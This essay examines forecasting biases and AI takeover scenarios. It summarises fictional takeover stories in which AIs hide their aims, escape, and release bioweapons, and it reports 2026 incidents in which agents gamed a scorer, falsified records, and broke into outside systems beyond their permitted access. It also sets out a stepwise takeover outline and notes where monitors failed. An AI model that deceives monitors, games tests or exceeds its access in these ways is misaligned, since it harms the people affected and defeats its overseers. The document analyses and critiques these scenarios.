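Detail makes a story easier to check, but it can also make the story seem more probable than it is. Psychologists call the extreme case the conjunction fallacy, which is judging a detailed event more probable than a simpler event that includes it. In the best-known test with professionals, published in 1983, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most were analysts for companies, universities or research institutes. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations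 in 1983. The other estimated the chance of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by the same suspension.

The invasion and suspension together cannot be more probable than the suspension alone, because every case of both is also a case of suspension. Yet the geometric mean of the estimates was 0.47 per cent for both and 0.14 per cent for the suspension alone. A 30 per cent fall in American oil consumption was likewise judged less probable (0.22 per cent) than the same fall together with a dramatic rise in prices (0.36 per cent). In a test with 245 students, the estimate was 2.2 per cent for a flood that drowned more than 1,000 people and 3.1 per cent for an earthquake causing such a flood.

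The added detail made the event seem more probable because it supplied a cause. When Tversky and Kahneman asked about a man chosen at random from a health survey, 58 per cent of respondents thought he was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than simply to have had a heart attack. When the question gave the age to a different man, only 29 per cent made the mistake. Adding a motive has the same effect. One group of students ranked the claim that a suspect had killed an employee "to prevent him from talking to the police" as more probable than another group ranked the killing alone.

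The professional forecasters in Istanbul gave estimates that depended on whether the question included a story. None of them contradicted themselves, because each saw only one version of the question. Poland had been under martial law for seven months, and the longer question may have reminded people of a danger that the shorter one did not bring to mind. If so, the low estimate was the worse one, and the story improved the forecast.

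Later studies found that the effect is real but does not appear in every case. Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, gave 1,032 people short descriptions of two characters. Linda is an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. Some respondents estimated how many of 100 people like her were bank tellers, and their average answer was about 10. Others estimated how many were bank tellers and feminists, and their average was about 19. The mistake did not appear for James, a college dropout from an artistic family. The average was 18 for Republicans and 15 for Republicans who were also artists. Paying people for correct answers helps only slightly. Yechiam and Zeif (2023), in *The effect of incentivization on the conjunction fallacy in judgments*, combined studies with 3,276 participants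 and found that payment raised the odds of a correct answer by a factor of 1.4. Both papers study judgments of this general kind, not professionals forecasting wars, so they support the Istanbul result only indirectly.

Tetlock tested something closer to a scenario exercise. As the economist Bryan Caplan describes it on Econlib (2006), Tetlock had political experts imagine how Canada might break up or how the Japanese economy might develop. Before the exercise, their probabilities for the possible outcomes added up to about 100 per cent. Afterwards the average expert's probabilities for Canada added up to 158 per cent, because every outcome seemed likelier once they had imagined it. LeCompte reports that in *Expert Political Judgment* the effect grew as the scenarios became more detailed, and was stronger for scenarios of change than for scenarios in which things stayed the same.

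The scenarios did the most harm to the forecasts of "foxes", Tetlock's name for open-minded experts who draw on many ideas. Foxes usually forecast better than "hedgehogs", who rely on one big theory, but hedgehogs refused to take the strange possibilities seriously. When foxes learned that their probabilities did not add up correctly, they tended to adjust them towards what the scenarios had suggested, while hedgehogs went back to their earlier figures.

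Caplan also reports that the exercise made forecasts less accurate, since it raised the probabilities of events that did not happen. I would put less weight on this than on the total of 158 per cent, which is a mistake whatever happened to Canada. Canada's survival is a single outcome, and Quebec came within about one percentage point of voting for sovereignty in 1995.

Stories can also make a danger feel close. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI system that helps people write about a possible future in their own lives. In two experiments, with 1,007 and 894 participants, people spent a few minutes writing such a story about cuts to science funding or a cyberattack on satellites, read an expert's story on the same subject, or wrote with the system about something unrelated. The personal stories made the risk feel closer than the expert's did, by 0.36 and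 0.38 standard deviations. Support for action was 0.54 standard deviations higher than after the expert's story for satellites, but only 0.16 higher for science funding, where it was not clearly higher than after unrelated writing. Harmsworth used a cruder version of this method in his 1895 Portsmouth serial, but he lost the election.

Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios useful for stimulating the imagination and showing that an outcome is feasible, but highly misleading as the main way to judge its probability. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a procedure for AI catastrophes that separates imagining an outcome from judging its probability. One team writes detailed scenarios, a separate team of insurance underwriters estimates the probability and cost of each, and the two repeat the process. The procedure is based on an American terrorism insurance programme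 in which insurers estimate what they would lose if a radioactive car bomb went off at a particular street corner in Atlanta. Carpenter and colleagues support the separation with a mathematical model but have not yet tried the procedure. The Strand did something similar in 1914, when Conan Doyle wrote the story and admirals judged how likely it was.

### Ten likely steps

Suppose a story has ten steps, and each has an 80 per cent chance of happening if all the earlier ones have happened. The whole story then has only about an 11 per cent chance of happening (0.8¹⁰), even though each step is likely. For the story to have an even chance, each step would need a probability of about 93 per cent.

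The usual reply is that a story stands for a family of similar paths, so if one step fails, events may reach the same ending by another route. The story as written has an 11 per cent chance. If events reach the ending in half of the other 89 per cent of cases, the ending has a 55 per cent chance. If they reach it in only a tenth of those cases, it has a 20 per cent chance. Two people can therefore agree on the chance of every step and still disagree widely about the chance of the ending, because they disagree about what happens when a step fails.

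For *The Battle of Dorking*, q is small, because Chesney gives the Germans no way to land if the fleet is at home. For the food shortage in "Danger!", q is larger, because an enemy could also cause it with mines, surface raiders or more submarines. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns about AI takeover, defends the scenario along these lines, as the most likely single story among many.

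Multiplying the probabilities of successive steps can also mislead. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded that institute, calls the misuse of this method the "multiple-stage fallacy". In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave each a 50 per cent chance, and arrived at about 2 per cent. Once Trump had passed four of them, Silver's method implied a 25 per cent chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets gave 74 per cent. Yudkowsky thinks people fail to imagine how much they would have learned by the time a late stage arrives. In this case, they would have learned that Trump was a stronger candidate than he first seemed. People also overlook other routes to the outcome and tend to give each stage a middling probability, so anyone can make an event look improbable by dividing it into enough stages.

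Yudkowsky had used Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chances of cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) as a bad example. Kaufman replied that his probabilities were already conditional on the earlier steps, and that he had left out other routes because he thought them much less likely. He wanted to see more cases before anyone called the method a fallacy. Another reader recalled that the best forecasters in a large forecasting project used the method all the time. Silver's estimate is only one case, so it is better evidence that the method is hard to apply than that it doesn't work.

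The same arithmetic can also raise the estimate of a danger. Tetlock and colleagues give the example of a 1 per cent chance of nuclear war each year. If the years are independent, the chance of at least one war in a century is 63 per cent, but people who average the yearly figures would still say 1 per cent. A single vivid story hides this risk because it shows one route in one year.

### Chance, fame and hindsight

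With more than 400 stories, some would be right by luck. If each had started its war in one of fifty plausible ways, chosen at random, about eight would have started with an attack on a Balkan prince. The opening of *The Great War of 189–* deserves more credit than a lucky guess because it works out how the attack leads to a general war.

The nine works in the tables are also a poor sample. *The Invasion of 1910* is famous because it sold well, but people remember "Danger!" and *The Land Ironclads* largely because something like what they describe happened later. A story about one weapon is soon forgotten if its prediction fails, while a bestseller about a whole war can be wrong and stay famous. That alone could make narrow stories look more accurate than broad ones.

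Hindsight also affects which questions a grader asks. A grader today asks about trenches, submarines and the length of the war, whereas one in 1913 might have asked who would win the great fleet battle in the North Sea. LeCompte reports Tetlock's finding that experts remember their own forecasts as more accurate than they were and their rivals' as less accurate. Conan Doyle seems to have done this in 1918. A historian who admires a writer can just as easily count the hits first and choose the categories afterwards.

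Researchers could reduce all three problems by drawing stories at random from Clarke's checklist. One group would record each story's features, and another group, without seeing that record, would grade the stories' claims against a list of questions fixed in advance. Sixty stories would be enough to detect only a large difference. For example, if half of thirty narrow stories passed and a quarter of thirty broad ones did, the difference would be borderline statistically significant.

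Even a perfect sample would test the stories against only one war. Schake, agreeing with Freedman about the limits of statistics, compares the history of war to a baseball season of 162 one-game seasons. The marks in the table also depend on one another. Trenches, hunger in Germany and the fall of the Russian monarchy all came about because the war was long. Bloch's best forecasts are therefore partly one forecast counted three times, and the novelists lost several marks for the single mistake of expecting a short war.

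Grading forecasts against events that nearly happened shows how much the grades depend on the outcome. Tetlock and colleagues did this with their old forecasts and found that the specialists' lead would have grown if Iran had acquired nuclear weapons before 2022 and disappeared if there had been a nuclear war. Similarly, if the Germans had taken Paris in September 1914 and France had made peace, the quick campaigns in the stories of the 1890s would seem realistic and Bloch would seem alarmist. The cavalry charges would still seem foolish, because machine guns would have killed the horsemen whoever won. Forecasters often say they were nearly right, so a grader who allows near misses has to allow them to every side.

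The case against the decisive first blow depends least on 1914, because Freedman and his reviewers can also point to 1941. But there are exceptions, such as Japan's surprise attack on Russia in 1904. Japan won that war in 19 months, and Neiberg notes that the attack helped create the model that later planners tried to copy.

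## Writing and checking an AI takeover story

The lessons from the war stories that apply best to AI scenarios are about how a plot fits together. A writer on AI can still ask which step the rest of the plot depends on, how the threatened side responds, and whether the author chose the danger to suit a policy demand.

Writers of AI takeover stories have less evidence to work from than the future-war writers had. Bloch could use the war of 1870 and the performance of real rifles, and Le Queux could copy notices that a German army had already posted. No AI system has ever taken over a country, so a takeover writer has nothing similar to copy. The old stories also had human enemies. Colomb and his colleagues could guess how Russia would react to the seizure of Belgrade because they knew how governments had behaved before, and historians could later check the enemy's plans in its naval files.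 A takeover writer has to invent the AI's aims as well as its moves.

A takeover warning can also be only partly tested. If the takeover happens, there may be nobody left to check the story, and if it doesn't, the author can say that the warning worked. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, complains that the best-known book on the subject relies on parables and a fictional AI instead of evidence. That complaint is fair about the ending of such a story, but most takeover stories have earlier steps, in which an AI hides what it is doing or a company carries on after a warning, and events can show whether such things happen.

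### Two takeover stories from 2025

The shorter of the two is *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 years* (Clymer, 2025), by the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer. In the story, AI models learn to operate computers in early 2025, and their developer uses them to build a much stronger successor, U3, which soon does most of the company's research. Some people worry that they can't follow U3's reasoning, but the company is racing its rivals and mostly ignores their concerns. U3 behaves helpfully while pursuing its own aims. It secretly takes control of the company's computers, spreads beyond them, sets off a war between great powers and releases biological weapons. A small number of people survive under its control.

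Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, tell the other story in three chapters of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). A fictional company, Galvanic, sets its new AI, Sable, to work on hard mathematical problems for sixteen hours on 200,000 chips. AI in Context, which retold the story in a 40-minute video, quotes the book's calculation in *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a person would need fourteen thousand years to think all of Sable's thoughts if each were worth one English word. Sable thinks in strings of numbers, and when its way of thinking changes, an alarm that should go off does not. It copies itself out of the company, starts a pandemic that lasts for years, makes itself far more intelligent and covers the Earth with its own machinery.

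| | Clymer's story | The Sable story |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | An AI that does AI research develops aims of its own and hides them | A new training method gives an AI unexpected abilities and strange aims |
| Step that carries most weight | U3 controls the company's computers and nobody stops it | Sable copies itself out and nobody notices |
| Human countermeasures | People raise concerns, and the company mostly ignores them | About half a dozen precautions before the escape, hardly any response after it |
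| Date | Two years from early 2025 | The near future, with no year |
| Ending | War and disease, with a few survivors | Everyone dies |
| Policy demand | Act on warnings even while rivals race ahead | A treaty to stop research that could lead to superintelligence |

Both plots need people not to react. Clymer's explains this by the race with rivals. On a page of their book's online supplement, *Why is Galvanic depicted as being insufficiently careful?*, Yudkowsky and Soares call the carelessness of Galvanic and of people in general "one of the weakest points in the story", and say that a company frightened enough by the first warnings would have shut Sable down. They still think the carelessness is realistic, and that a more careful company would only postpone the disaster unless it stopped altogether. On another page, *Why is Galvanic depicted as being fairly careful?*, they say they had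 the company take some precautions so that readers wouldn't attribute Sable's victory to their own cynicism about AI companies.

Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, lists defences that the people in the story never use. Biological laboratories and AI companies could tighten their security, and cheap AI models could read everything a stronger model writes and look for signs of malice. He also objects that the rest of the world doesn't change. Intelligence agencies blame human hackers for Sable's attacks, and nobody suspects an AI of starting the plague. Yet by then Sable can prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, and deliberately leaves it unsolved to avoid attention. By September 2026, two real AI companies had published long reports about their own systems breaking into other people's computers, so an intelligence agency investigating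 a strange attack now has good reason to suspect an AI.

The deeper disagreement is about what follows the escape. In *Resources for Part II*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that the story "isn't a prediction" and that each added choice lowers the chance of that exact path. They think the outcome is easier to predict than the route. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) gives their comparison with a chess program, which will beat any human player although nobody can predict its moves. Applied to the arithmetic of the ten-step story, their claim is that a failed step nearly always leads to the same ending by another route. Kraus replies that intelligence is not the same as power. The chess comparison is weaker than it looks, because a chess program starts with as many pieces as its opponent, while an AI that has just escaped owns no factories, laboratories or soldiers.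 It would have to get them while billions of people, and perhaps billions of other AI agents, had some chance to interfere.

Yudkowsky and Soares also slowed the plot down. They say in *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?* that a faster story would have felt less plausible, although they think real events could easily go faster. The political writers before 1914 had the same reason to leave out what readers would find incredible. But Yudkowsky and Soares mean the ending literally. In *Part II*, the index to these pages, they describe it as their "actual best guess" at what is physically possible. A reader who has only the book can't easily tell that they adjusted the pace for plausibility but not the ending.

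### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI gave tens of thousands of AI agents a series of hacking exercises and meant each agent to work alone. By mistake, some of the exercises were impossible. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat, and on 8 July one started a message board that others found. About 1,200 agents used it, and within a week they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They could soon produce the right answers, but they expected the automatic scorer to read the records of their work and fail any agent that had cheated. OpenAI had apparently never built such a check. About 700 of the agents then attacked Hugging Face. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in a summary under the same title that the most common reason was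 to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it.

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know its agents were attacking Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the main model was an internal prototype that the company had not intended to release.

At the end of July Anthropic disclosed that it had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. The search had missed some runs, and in August the company found a fourth incident, from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe. In all four cases the instructions told Claude that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. (In a separate case, which Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security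 efforts* (2026) mentions, the UK AI Security Institute had given a Claude model internet access on purpose, and it took unauthorised actions there.)

The incidents match the stories in several ways. The agents left the boundaries of their tests, some looked for ways to alter the records of their actions, and OpenAI missed an attack that went on for days. Anthropic's case is a little like Sable's silent alarm. The new monitors that Anthropic later tested, which read a model's reasoning, would have missed the worst incident because the model had reasoned so persuasively that its surroundings were simulated.

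U3 and Sable have long-term plans, whereas the OpenAI agents were trying to pass a test and the Claude models were trying to finish an exercise. Sable is one mind spread over many machines, but the July agents were separate programs that had to find one another, argue, and share out the work. Some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the rest. According to the version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* on the forum LessWrong, one agent refused to join the attack because it judged the attack malicious. Neither U3 nor Sable has to deal with a dissenter. The agents also made little effort to stay hidden from people. About 7 per cent of the transcripts METR studied contained falsified entries, but these were small tests that a person could easily notice, and the agents were mostly trying to fool the scorer.

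In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026), another investigator, an expert who had followed the news, lists five things she had wrong beforehand. She had thought that a few agents were involved, that they had hardly communicated, and that they wanted to steal the answers. She had not foreseen that they would make sacrifices for each other or try to falsify records. She now feels that, compared with the cheating that AI models did six months earlier, the incident is "more than 50% of the way" to a full AI takeover. She fears that within another six months agents could set up a hidden operation inside an AI company, draw newer models into it, and slowly gain control of the company and then of the governments that depend on it.

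Cotra's estimate is a judgement about how fast the behaviour changed, and there is no scale for measuring the distance. The later steps need an aim that lasts after the test is over, which the reports don't contain. Agents that stop caring once they have a passing score have no reason to take over a government. Cotra answers that the next jump in ambition could be as large as the last one, and since she was surprised once, that is a reasonable worry.

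The reports leave other questions open. METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which chose the dates they would examine and could remove non-public details, and they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they call unreliable. OpenAI has said that its agents were using such message boards in training from May and compromised OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, but the investigation covered neither event. A reader on LessWrong argued that companies should have to give independent investigators the kind of access that American air-crash investigators get. The incidents also give little evidence of how often such things happen in ordinary use, because Anthropic had switched off its usual safeguards for the tests. They don't show whether any AI is hiding long-term aims either, since an agent that hid them well would leave few signs.

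Explanations of motive can change quickly too. In July Anthropic thought its models had attacked real targets because they took them for part of a simulation. In its September assessment, it withdrew this explanation as too strong, after its researchers had rerun the worst case, in which Claude Mythos 5 put a malicious package in a public software library. They edited the evidence to make it plainer that the model was on the real internet, but the model mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now describes the fault as biased reasoning combined with recklessness. It found no goal beyond the task, no cooperation between agents and no attempt to hide evidence. Two newer models did similar harm in about 30 per cent of simulated repeats, against about 80 per cent for Mythos 5.

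### A six-step outline with numbers

The outline below roughly follows the order of events that Cotra fears. Each percentage is the chance of that step if all the earlier ones have happened and people ignore the early signs. The figures are invented to show the method and are not a forecast.

| Step | Chance | Early sign | Likely human response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. By the end of 2028 AI agents do most of a leading company's research | 90% | Few employees can explain recent results | Governments and investors ask for outside audits |
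| 2. Many of the agents share an aim that their developers did not intend and that lasts from task to task | 40% | Agents in unrelated tests take the same unrequested action | The company retrains the model and tests it again |
| 3. The agents hide the aim from routine tests | 50% | The agents' records disagree with records they cannot edit | The company adds monitors and keeps using the agents |
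| 4. They run copies of themselves that the company does not know about | 50% | The company uses more computing power than its projects explain | The company stops the agents and calls in investigators |
| 5. The hidden copies gain influence over the company's newer models and its monitoring | 50% | Alarms become rarer while activity grows | The government shuts down data centres |
| 6. Governments and armies depend on those models, and the AIs gain lasting control | 40% | Officials can no longer do essential work without them | Officials try to go back to older systems |

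Multiplying the six figures gives a 1.8 per cent chance for this outline alone. Other routes would raise the total chance of a takeover.

Now suppose people respond to the sign at step 4. In March 2029 the owner of a data centre bills the company for more computing time than its projects account for. An outside auditor compares the bill with the agents' records and finds that they do not match. The company's operating licence requires it to stop all its agents within a day, and it does so, although a rival is only two months behind. Engineers go back to an older, weaker model for urgent work. Investigators find hidden copies at two other data centres and remove them. The rival stops too, because it has been using a similar training method and fears the same fault. Nine months later both companies start again with a different training method.

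The story reaches step 4 in 9 per cent of cases. Suppose the early sign is visible in 80 per cent of those cases, the company acts on it half the time, and acting works three times out of four. The response then ends the story in 30 per cent of those cases (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.75), and the total falls from 1.8 to about 1.3 per cent. If the company always acted on the sign, the total would be about 0.7 per cent. If it acted only half the time and, after half of its successes, trained a successor that had the same aim but no longer gave the sign, the total would be about 1.5 per cent. Yudkowsky and Soares warn about this last case, describing companies that try one clever plan after another until the warning signs stop.

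Writing the branch out shows that the response depends on someone outside the company keeping records the agents can't change, a duty to stop that already exists, and an older model good enough for urgent work. The least believable part is that the rival also stops. AI 2027 has a similar problem in its slowdown ending, and a writer who wants to recommend a policy would have to deal with it here.

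Real events can then change particular figures. OpenAI's failure to notice the July attack is a reason to lower the 80 per cent chance of a visible sign. Its decision to let outsiders investigate is weaker evidence that companies act on warnings, because the attack was already public. The incident provides little evidence about step 2, since the agents were trying to pass their test.

### Stories as training data

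In 1915 people claimed, with little evidence, that "Danger!" had given Germany the idea for its submarine blockade. A takeover story could more directly affect the danger it describes, because developers train AI models on text from the internet, including stories about AI. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) raises the concern that a model might turn against people if its training text teaches it that powerful AI tends to do so. The paper cites a study in which training on documents about cheating led a model to cheat. It suggests filtering out "AI doom" text, though this might make the model less capable.

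In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the idea by training four models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models have. Each model learned from about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and only the text about AI differed. One model got ordinary internet text. For the second, the researchers removed most discussion of AI by replacing about 9 per cent of the documents. The other two got ordinary text plus about 1 per cent of specially written documents, which showed AIs behaving badly for one model and behaving well under pressure for the other. The researchers then tested all four on thousands of imaginary situations, each with a choice between an acceptable action and a harmful one.

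| Training text | Harmful choices, questions that the added documents covered | Harmful choices, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

One of the questions comes from AI 2027, where Agent-4 has to decide whether to make its successor loyal to its developers or to itself. The question asks the model to decide the same thing.

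The documents about well-behaved AI had by far the largest effect, and it lasted through the further training that developers use to make a model helpful and safe. When the researchers also told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on these documents chose the harmful action 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the ordinary model. The extra documents about badly behaved AI had a small effect, which didn't extend to the other questions. After further training, the model that had seen them did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues think that seeing bad behaviour early may make it easier to train away.

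This evidence does not show that takeover stories make AI dangerous. The second model's training data lacked most discussion of AI, including news and research, so its better behaviour can't be attributed to the missing stories. The test asked models to choose between two written answers, which is much simpler than acting as an agent for a day. Tice and colleagues could not afford to repeat the training to see how much the results vary by chance, and they left out some of the training methods that the leading companies now use. A single novella would also be a tiny part of the billions of tokens they added. For the 2026 incidents, Anthropic searched its training for the source of Mythos 5's biased reasoning and found no single cause.

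A writer therefore has no good reason to withhold a takeover story, but she has some reason to include an AI that considers the harmful course and rejects it. Many of the documents about well-behaved AI include such an AI. Tice and colleagues also suggest that detailed accounts of how people monitor an AI's reasoning could help a model detect when someone is watching, and a story can easily do without them.

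### Practices that the cases support

- Spend the most care on the step that everything else depends on. Chesney hurried past the loss of the British fleet.
- Give the threatened side time to respond, and write one version in which the response works. Conan Doyle left out convoys.
- Put a number on each step. The admirals could correct the number of submarines in "Danger!" because the story gave one.
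- Print the probability next to the date. Many readers took the year in AI 2027's title for its authors' median forecast.
- Publish the critics alongside the story, as the Strand did. Le Queux's readers could not see how far his advisers had disagreed.
- Imagine a different policy demand and see whether the danger would change. Le Queux needed a German landing to support Roberts's campaign.
- Write a second version in which the AI has other aims, or in which there are many AIs instead of one. Even Cotra misjudged how many agents took part in July and what they wanted.
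- List the claims that will fall due within a year, and ask somebody else to grade them. Conan Doyle graded "Danger!" himself and passed over his own mistake.
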